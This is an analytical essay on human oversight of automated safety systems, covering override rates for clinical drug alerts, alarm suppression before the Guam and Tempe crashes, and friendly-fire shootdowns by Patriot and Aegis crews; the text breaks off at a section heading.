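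Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its later repeats for the same patient, compared with 51.9% for those who had accepted it at first. This could be because they were overloaded, or because they had learned that the reminder was useless for that patient. It could also be that the answer to the reminder had not changed since the last visit.

The researchers could learn much less about drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate had almost no room to fall. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and physicians 0.2%. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may be more willing to follow the software's advice because they have less training in pharmacology. That would match the evidence from drivers and pilots that people who are confident in their own skill dismiss a machine more readily.

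### The trial of a nearly hard stop

One way to respond to doctors clicking past soft alerts is to make the alerts harder to override. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010. The trial focused on warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic sold as Bactrim. Strom considered this one of very few drug pairs with a proven, serious interaction. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

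Between August 2006 and February 2007 the team randomised 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. When clinicians in one group ordered the second drug, the software blocked the order unless they certified that the patient needed both. Certifying was deliberately inconvenient, and according to the medical news site HCPLive, clinicians had to phone the pharmacy. The other group had standard practice, which sources describe differently. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, describes an intervention by a pharmacist, while HCPLive describes a pop-up that clinicians could easily override. It would be harder for the block to improve on a pharmacist's advice than on a pop-up.

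The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the nearly-hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have led to a desirable response, so the nearly hard stop seems to have changed about 85 decisions.

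The stop also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two waiting for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. It had at first rejected the study because the stop seemed so certain to work that leaving any patients without it would be unethical.

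It is unclear whether the delays did lasting damage. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the system "actually hurt people". The trial also does not show how many bleeds the stop prevented, because its main measure was what clinicians ordered. By that measure, a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient urgently needed would have counted as a success. About 300 patients a year at the university's hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

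One delay for every 21 changed decisions might be acceptable if many of those decisions would have led to serious bleeding, but might not be if doctors were already monitoring most of the patients closely. Later research gives some reason to doubt the benefit. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight controlled studies with a total of 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts modestly changed prescribing, but the researchers found no significant fall in the adverse interactions that the alerts targeted. The estimate was imprecise, compatible with anything from a 44% reduction in the odds to a 34% increase.

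Reviews that include other kinds of drug alert are more favourable. Almost all of the 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes also reported a benefit. One exception was an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. More patients developed surgical-site infections after the hospital introduced it.

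### Cutting alerts without losing the true ones

A hospital can also try to make alerts worth reading by removing the poor ones. At Gunma University Hospital in Japan, 81% of doctors who answered a survey said they saw too many alerts, and 55% said they sometimes dismissed them unread. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects of removing two types of alert that together had interrupted the hospital's doctors about 13,000 times a month. One type only noted that a drug was powerful, and prescriptions of such drugs did not rise after its removal. The other warned that the hospital would earn less for a prescription of seven or more drugs. The share of such prescriptions rose by about half a percentage point, so that alert may have been discouraging a few of them. The hospital saw no resulting harm to patients. The analysis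 tracked prescribing and did not measure whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

Stronger evidence comes from a trial with 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units, which switched in random order to a system that warned only of high-risk drug combinations. The units gave 12% fewer of these combinations after the switch, and Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) reports that patients also spent less time in intensive care. However, only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so in the other four the trial tested adding alerts rather than removing them. The 12% figure also counts only combinations on the high-risk list, so it doesn't measure harm from those that the designers left off.

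Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts because the patient had already taken the drug. Nobody has yet tested whether this is safe. In 52% of alerts, the patient had received the drug after the allergy was recorded, which is decent evidence of tolerance. The case for suppressing the other 18%, about 18,500 alerts, is weaker because those patients' only known doses came before the allergy was recorded. For some of them, an earlier dose may have caused the recorded reaction.

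Another remedy is to keep the alerts but make only the serious ones hard to dismiss. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, describe a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital that uses three tiers of alert.

| Tier | What the doctor must do | Alerts in 2024 | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
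| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The hospital didn't assign alerts to tiers at random, so some of the difference may reflect the kinds of error in each. Still, requiring doctors to type a reason seems to have much of the effect of a hard veto while letting them proceed if they need to. The hospital also found a large gap in its own rules. Until April 2024, the system flagged two to four doses a month of one nasal spray. After pharmacists corrected the limits for children, it flagged 3,022 in May. If the new limits are right, the old ones had been missing thousands of wrong doses, which no study of overrides would have revealed.

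Machine learning may allow larger cuts in the number of alerts. A system called MedAware looks for prescriptions that may be errors. According to *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, it gave nearly 100 times fewer alerts at Sheba Medical Center in Israel than the hospital's older rules, and the alerts were five times more clinically relevant. If that means the share of relevant alerts rose fivefold, the total number of relevant alerts fell to about a twentieth. Many of the lost alerts may have been repeats, but the published comparison doesn't rule out the loss of true warnings. In a study at two Boston medical centres, reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of MedAware's alerts clinically valid, and the existing software would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. MedAware therefore finds some dangers that the existing software misses, but a sample of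 alerts can't show how many dangers MedAware misses.

A general-purpose language model may increase the number of unhelpful alerts. In *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, ChatGPT-5 flagged more interactions in intensive-care patients than a standard rule-based checker did, with lower specificity. The checker is imperfect, so some of the extra warnings may have been correct.

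### How far the hospital resembles a military command

Takizawa and colleagues blame part of the excess at Gunma on departments that each added alerts for their own purposes, with nobody responsible for the total. Lawyers, intelligence staff and airspace controllers in a military headquarters could easily do the same, each adding a check that looks reasonable alone. As with the Philadelphia delays, a hard veto on a strike or an interception can leave friendly troops or civilians unprotected. A commander who measures the veto by how often people obey it will count those cases as successes.

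Any system that refers a disputed action to a second person needs a rule for when that person doesn't answer. In Shanghai, if a pharmacist was online but did not respond within 30 seconds, the prescription went through. An air defence crew may have less than 30 seconds in total, and letting the action proceed by default is much more serious when the action is firing a missile.

Other features of hospitals are harder to reproduce in military settings. Warfarin will interact with the same antibiotic next year, whereas an enemy can learn what triggers a gatekeeper's veto and what doesn't. A patient who has taken a drug safely before will probably tolerate it again, but an uneventful strike on one building is little evidence of who is inside the next. A doctor can usually check the chart or ask the patient, while a commander may have only the system's output. Hospitals can also learn from thousands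 of past overrides, and the reviewers in Poly and colleagues' studies agreed closely when judging them. Military commands make far fewer comparable decisions, often never find out what would have happened otherwise, and may not agree afterwards on whether the veto was right.

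## Warnings and brakes suppressed before the Guam and Tempe crashes

Hospitals that remove useless drug alerts make a gatekeeper more permissive, and the loss of protection may go unnoticed until a rare danger arises. Before two fatal crashes, on Guam in 1997 and in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, engineers had suppressed a safety system because they worried about false or nuisance alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both crashes and concluded that the suppression had reduced safety in each case.

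### The altitude warning at Guam

At 1:42 a.m. on 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, hit a hill about three miles short of the runway at Guam. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The radio beam that guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the captain had to descend in steps, staying above 2,000 feet until one point on the approach and above 1,440 feet until the next. He went below both limits too early. It was dark and raining, and he had said that he was sleepy.

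American air traffic control has used software called the minimum safe altitude warning to catch this kind of error since 1977. The software runs in the radar system on the ground and compares an aircraft's present and predicted altitude with a safe minimum for the area. If the aircraft is too low, the software alerts the controller, who then has to warn the pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) installed the warning at Guam in 1990 to cover everything within 55 nautical miles of the radar. Controllers thought it gave too many false alerts. In 1993 the FAA developed new software that switched off the alerts within 54 nautical miles, which took effect in February 1995. This left only a ring one mile wide, less than 4% of the original area and almost all of it over the sea.

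According to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the FAA intended the change as a temporary solution to nuisance warnings but could not explain the specific reasons for it. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, a web page about the crash, mentions only "reliability concerns". FAA inspectors noticed the change in July 1995 but recorded it as an "informational" item, which required no action. A software update in 1996 preserved it, and the next inspection report, in April 1997, did not mention it.

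In 1989 an airliner approaching Kansas City struck four transmission cables in a zone where the FAA had switched off the same kind of alert to reduce false alarms. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such zones small, and in January 1994 it accepted the agency's new guidance as a sufficient response. The FAA delivered the new software to Guam that same month.

### Would the warning have saved Flight 801?

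When investigators simulated the flight with the warning's original settings, the alarm went off 64 seconds before impact, with the aircraft at 1,700 feet. By that point in the actual flight, the radar controller had handed the aircraft over to the airport tower, which had no working radar display. The radar controller would have had to alert the tower controller, who would then have radioed the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time for both calls and for the crew to avoid the hill. It listed the switched-off warning as a contributing factor. The probable cause, it found, was the captain's poor preparation and flying, together with his colleagues' failure to monitor him.

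The simulation is good evidence of when the alarm would have sounded, but weaker evidence of what the controller would have done. He was still responsible for monitoring the flight but had stopped doing so. A separate, visual-only warning appeared on his other radar display six seconds before impact and stayed on for at least 23 seconds afterwards, but he didn't notice it. An audible alarm would have been harder to miss, but he would also have been used to hearing false ones.

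The FAA restored the full warning 17 days after the crash, with settings adjusted to reduce false alerts. Controllers then received about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, they would have received roughly 16,000 during the two and a half years the warning was switched off. If Flight 801 had triggered the only true alarm in that period, the positive predictive value would have been far lower than in any of the laboratory experiments. Even controllers, who can check an alarm against the radar, may miss true ones. After a light aircraft crashed near Washington in 1996, killing three people, controllers could not recall any of the four altitude alerts it had triggered. An investigator found heavy paper taped over the alarm's only speaker in the radar room.

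The crew of Flight 801 also had a warning system on board, but it left them much less time. Twelve seconds before impact, it announced that they had reached their minimum height, and three seconds later it warned that they were descending too fast. "Sink rate okay," the first officer replied. He called for the landing to be abandoned about seven seconds before impact, and the captain gave the order about four seconds later.

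Nothing in the investigation suggests that the crew knew the ground-based warning was off. The FAA's 1995 inspection report said that a notice to pilots had gone out, but neither agency could find one, and the FAA said it would not normally issue one. The FAA said it had told pilots about a similar outage at Aspen, Colorado, where the warning was out of service because mountains had caused so many false alerts. Without such a notice, a crew could easily take the absence of a warning as a sign that their altitude was safe.

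### Six seconds in Tempe

A Volvo SUV struck and killed Elaine Herzberg on the evening of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using the car to test an automated driving system, with one operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), and the braking could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the system treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator could take control. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could otherwise cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

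If the danger remained after one second, the system braked up to its limits, but only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

NTSB investigators reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car first detected the pedestrian with radar, and its later classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

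| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Herzberg classified as | Predicted path and system response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating several times | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
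| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path; system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around her; braking suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds; system starts a plan to slow gradually |
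| 0.02 | 39 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system detected Herzberg early enough but never recognized that she was crossing the road. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not use her steady movement towards the car's lane. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. Its designers had also not included crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals, although Uber trained its operators to watch for people doing this.

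When the suppression began, the car was 1.2 seconds from impact and could no longer stop in time, since full braking from 44 mph took about 2.1 seconds. But a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, assuming that the brakes responded at once, suggests that braking within Uber's limits from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35. With the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. The one-second delay therefore mattered most in combination with the limit on how quickly braking could build up.

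### Layers that each presume another

The one-second delay could help only if the operator had already seen the danger, because the system gave her no signal when the suppression began. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes her as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. Uber expected her to take control if the hazard was real and to let the car continue if it was not. The alarm sounded at the end of that second, 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for anyone to respond.

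The Tempe operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again six seconds before impact and did not look up until one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also called this distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the poor monitoring that often follows when a machine rarely fails. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

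Uber had reason to know that its operators did not always watch the road. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its ban on phones, fired nine and retrained the others. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat to log unusual events. After a new tablet made logging easier, Uber removed the second employee, which also let it run more cars. The NTSB thought a second person might have spotted a hazard or reminded the operator to keep watching.

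The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. It avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic, since Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was meant to handle pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly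 before hitting it.

Several layers of protection are much safer than one only if they don't all fail together. Suppose an automatic brake and an operator each miss 10% of dangers, independently. Together they miss 1%. Engineers then relax the brake until it misses half of all dangers, because they expect the operator to catch 90% of what it misses. But the operator has come to trust the car and now also misses half. Together they miss 25%, though each change might have looked reasonable to someone who assumed the other layer still worked as before.

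The evidence that people reasoned this way is strongest for the braking delay, because Uber's design explicitly relied on the operator. Uber and Volvo gave technical reasons for switching off the Volvo system, and Uber gave operational reasons for removing the second employee. The companies may never have asked whether the remaining safeguards were enough. Either way, each decision made safety depend more on an operator whom Uber hardly checked.

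Guam had a similar weakness. The radar controller stopped watching the flight after handing it to a tower that could not track it on radar, and the first officer and flight engineer did not challenge the captain's early descent until the last few seconds. However, there is no record that the FAA switched off its warning because it expected someone else to notice an aircraft flying too low.

### How much suppression is reasonable?

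A system that brakes hard at every possible hazard would also be dangerous, because a driver behind may not stop in time. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development, since such systems make mistakes. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 another vehicle hit them from behind. Those 25 could reflect needless braking, but the NTSB did not say what caused them, and cars are often hit from behind when they brake for good reason.

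This is a good argument for some restraint, but a weak one for Uber's design. Sounding an alarm when the suppression began would have added little risk of rear-end collisions, though frequent false alarms might have taught operators to ignore it. Braking hard when a crash looked unavoidable could have saved a life if the hazard was real, though it would have carried more risk than an alarm if the hazard was false. The FAA also had a middle option at Guam, between tolerating every false alert and switching off nearly all of them, as it showed by adjusting the settings within weeks of the crash. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system cut nuisance activations without losing its protection.

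Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later with a very different system. The company had shortened the suppression period in stages, checking the effect, before removing the period entirely. The car could now brake hard to soften a collision as well as to prevent one, and its braking force could build four times as fast. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

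The company also changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands should take priority, so that the factory automatic braking could stay enabled. It went back to putting two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that chimed and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

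Uber reported that removing the suppression had not increased hard braking for false emergencies. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Uber ran the new tests on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed a car can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, so it should need emergency braking less often for both real and false hazards.

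## Patriot and Aegis air defence crews

Unlike Uber's operator, who had to act when the car did too little, an air defence crew has to stop a weapon that is about to fire when it shouldn't. The US Army's Patriot system, which uses a ground radar and guided missiles against aircraft and incoming missiles, has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, with the operator in the loop, the computer picks out threats but cannot fire until the operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, with the operator on the loop, it fires at anything that meets its criteria unless the operator stops it. In either mode, the crew can abort a missile in flight.

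The crew therefore holds a veto over the computer. An electronic system called identification friend or foe (IFF) provides another check. It sends a radio signal to an aircraft, whose transponder should answer with a code. A valid encrypted answer keeps the Patriot's computer from classifying a friendly aircraft as a hostile missile. If no answer comes, the aircraft may be an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder.

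*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had by then worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, heard this from one of the manufacturer's engineers. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where there are more aircraft and objects are easier to confuse with one another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

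That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Scuds arrive too fast for a person to handle each step of the response, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none was shot down. He says the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot.

### One minute to judge a Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew checked for an identification friend or foe (IFF) response, got none, and fired, killing both airmen.

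The crew had about one minute to decide. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. The British board of inquiry also found that the computer's criteria were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than only those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fitted them.

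The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The airmen had no reason to use the procedure for returning without IFF. Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for the simpler, unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft used, though a transponder without power might not have answered that either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and saw little of the wider air traffic.

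The crew made an error of commission when they followed the computer's wrong classification, but it is less clear that they were biased, given what they knew. The computer reported a missile, the IFF check gave no reason to doubt it, and they could have died if it was real and they waited. They also followed the rules of engagement. Any excessive trust in the system was consistent with their Army training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at recognising false alarms.

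A person probably authorised the shot, although sources differ on which mode the battery was using. The British summary says that the crew launched the missile, and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes them as acting on the computer's recommendation. Kahn and colleagues also report that a person confirmed the shot in some of the 2003 incidents. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which sounds as if the computer fired by itself, but the British summary uses "autonomous" to describe a battery working without its own links to headquarters. Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both 2003 shootdowns, but he does not say which setting this battery had.

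### How "ready" became "fire"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby, which let the computer stay in automatic mode but prevented it from firing. This was in effect a hard veto on every shot, and a single order could lift it.

In early April a Patriot radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only standby was keeping the launchers from firing. As soon as a launcher was ready, the computer fired it at the false track.

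The missile was a PAC-3, which uses its own radar seeker near the end of its flight to hit the target directly. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The missile hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have done what the director intended. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Standby was also a crude safeguard because it blocked shots at real and false missiles alike. It could help only if somebody used the pause to check the track, and ballistic missiles leave very little time for that.

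An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the director for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He argues that the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged, and he doubts that the launch crew ever knew an F/A-18 was involved, because they saw a ballistic missile track. This is a good defence against a charge of misidentifying an aircraft, but a weaker one against the board's actual charge, that the director had enough evidence to abort, because Hawley doesn't set out what that evidence was. Even so, a reprimand would not have changed the arrangement in which the same words could mean "prepare" or "fire" depending on a setting at another site.

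The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this took Patriot "out of the fight", because there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile hits. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out what harm the stricter veto would have done. The Air Force still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

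### Nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot was defending. The batteries engaged all nine, with eight clear successes and one probable success.

In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot batteries shot down two of these aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. The error rate per flight was very low, but real missiles were so rare that two of the 11 engagements were mistakes, and the positive predictive value of a decision to fire was about 82%. To raise it to 99% with the same nine missiles, the batteries could have shot down no more than about one aircraft per 450,000 sorties.

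The 82% figure covers only shots, not everything the computer flagged. Crews may have seen other false tracks and held their fire, in which case the computer's warnings were less than 82% reliable. But if crews believed the system was right about four times in five, their compliance is unsurprising. Most students in Manzey's chemical plant experiment also obeyed alarms of roughly that reliability, though nobody had trained them to trust the alarms.

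The Defense Science Board found three main shortfalls. The first was the encrypted IFF, which "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The second was poor communication between air defence systems, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software. Largely automatic operation by crews who trusted the computer would suit a heavy missile attack, but this war had about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The panel recommended repairing the IFF, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more oversight and control.

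### What Hawley thinks a crew can do

Hawley accepts most of this diagnosis but is less hopeful about human oversight. His main complaint about the automatic mode is that it is nearly all or nothing, with few "decision leverage points" where operators can influence the computer's logic while it runs. Without such points, a crew can only watch for a mistake and try to stop it in time. Having more of them might, for instance, let a crew allow the computer to fire freely at steep, fast tracks but require the crew's approval before it fires at anything that could be an aircraft.

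In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer, in effect, is that nobody can keep watch reliably. He says it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system dependably.

Hawley thinks the Army made the task harder. After 1991 it cut training and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and soldiers who could complete them went on to operate the system. He considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew fully automated in practice, whatever its setting. If so, the Tornado battery's mode matters less, because an operator who approves whatever the computer recommends adds a delay but little protection.

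After 2003, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions, and taught trainees how to query the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training by much, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. In tests of later software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

Hawley had warned against the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some reason to see the shootdowns as vindication. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board, which had no such stake, criticised the same habit of trusting the system. None of them can show how much difference better training alone would have made. The British board concluded that a working transponder would have saved the Tornado, even with the same crew.

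More human control would not have fully solved the problem either. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses US military operations, reports that friendly fire caused 17% of American casualties during major combat in Iraq in 2003. In Afghanistan, misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. CNA recommends making more of the critical decisions before the moment of firing. For the Tornado, that could have meant narrower missile criteria, loaded IFF codes, and a route home that took account of the Patriots' positions.

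### How the Navy governs a similar system

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends warships, does much the same job as Patriot and can also fire without human approval. Its crews can separately turn on automatic functions that query IFF, identify tracks, discard false ones, or recommend targets. They can automate one task without handing over the rest, which is some of the flexibility Hawley found missing in Patriot. Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army and Navy have governed these systems.

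| | Army, Patriot in 2003 | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement | Decisions by sailors |
| Who identifies a track | Mainly the computer | Several qualified sailors, even when the system is in an autonomous mode |
| What training says about errors | Trust the system and engage early | IFF may be faulty, so send aircraft to look |
| No IFF answer and little time | The track can qualify as a hostile missile | Assume an enemy |

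The two approaches become similar under pressure, as the last row shows. A Navy training manual warned sailors about faulty IFF but also told them to treat an aircraft as hostile if it gave no correct answer and time was short. In that situation, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would be in much the same danger from either service.

The comparison is also an unfair test of the two philosophies. Patriot's main task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion than most aircraft. The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the worst accident involving Aegis, so it may describe lessons from that accident rather than the training of the crew involved.

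### Did the Vincennes crew distrust Aegis?

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. The airliner climbed along a commercial air corridor towards Dubai, on a course that would have taken it almost directly over the ship. The Vincennes fired two missiles when the airliner was about nine nautical miles away, killing all 290 people on board.

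The Aegis sensors had collected accurate data. Kahn and colleagues treat the accident as a case in which people trained to be sceptical of a machine failed to trust it when it was right. They write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. But in a review included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the makers of Aegis never said it could identify types of aircraft. The ship was receiving a civilian IFF code, but a military aircraft could send the same code as a disguise, so the crew had to judge from the evidence whether the aircraft was civilian.

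The data and the crew's reports conflicted most clearly on altitude. The captain received correct figures until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the sailor who passed on tactical information began reporting that it was descending, as an attacker might. The airliner was actually climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. The captain made his decision only 20 to 30 seconds after the first wrong report.

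The crew do not seem to have distrusted Aegis, since Crowe's review mentions nobody questioning its readings. They put too much faith in one reading. Soon after Flight 655 took off, an operator picked up a military IFF code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced the aircraft as an F-14. Flight 655 was not sending that code. The operator's equipment was still querying the area around the airfield, because it did not follow a selected target automatically, and unusual atmospheric conditions may have carried a reply from another aircraft. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else challenged the F-14 label.

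The crew's expectations can explain both errors. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. Once the crew believed that a fighter was approaching, a report that it was descending would have seemed plausible. Three others on watch supported that report, but the investigators could not establish whether they had reached the same conclusion independently.

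The crew was also under a lot of stress. The ship had a jammed gun and was heeling over in a hard turn at 30 knots, and the captain had less than five minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

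The displays probably made the mistake easier to make. Crowe suggested that the large shared screens should show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which implies that the crew had to work this out from changing numbers. He also asked for more work to adapt the displays to rapid decisions. Later Navy-sponsored research, cited by Kahn and colleagues, also pointed to interface design and to confirmation bias, the tendency to see what fits an existing belief.

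The evidence for expectation is therefore stronger than the evidence for distrust. Stress and the displays made an expected but wrong reading harder to catch. It is impossible to tell from one event how much each factor contributed, and the investigators never satisfactorily explained the altitude error.

Crowe doubted that a correct altitude would have changed the outcome, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and was not answering. In his view, the captain had every right to suspect it "until proved otherwise". He may be right, but he was not a neutral judge. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* records that he had first told the public the airliner was diving, outside its normal corridor, at more than 500 mph. Fogarty found that it was climbing, inside the corridor, at 400 to 475 mph. Crowe accepted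 that whether an aircraft is climbing or descending could be a "significant indicator".

The Navy disciplined nobody, but the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defence secretary promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

### A broken IFF on the Gettysburg

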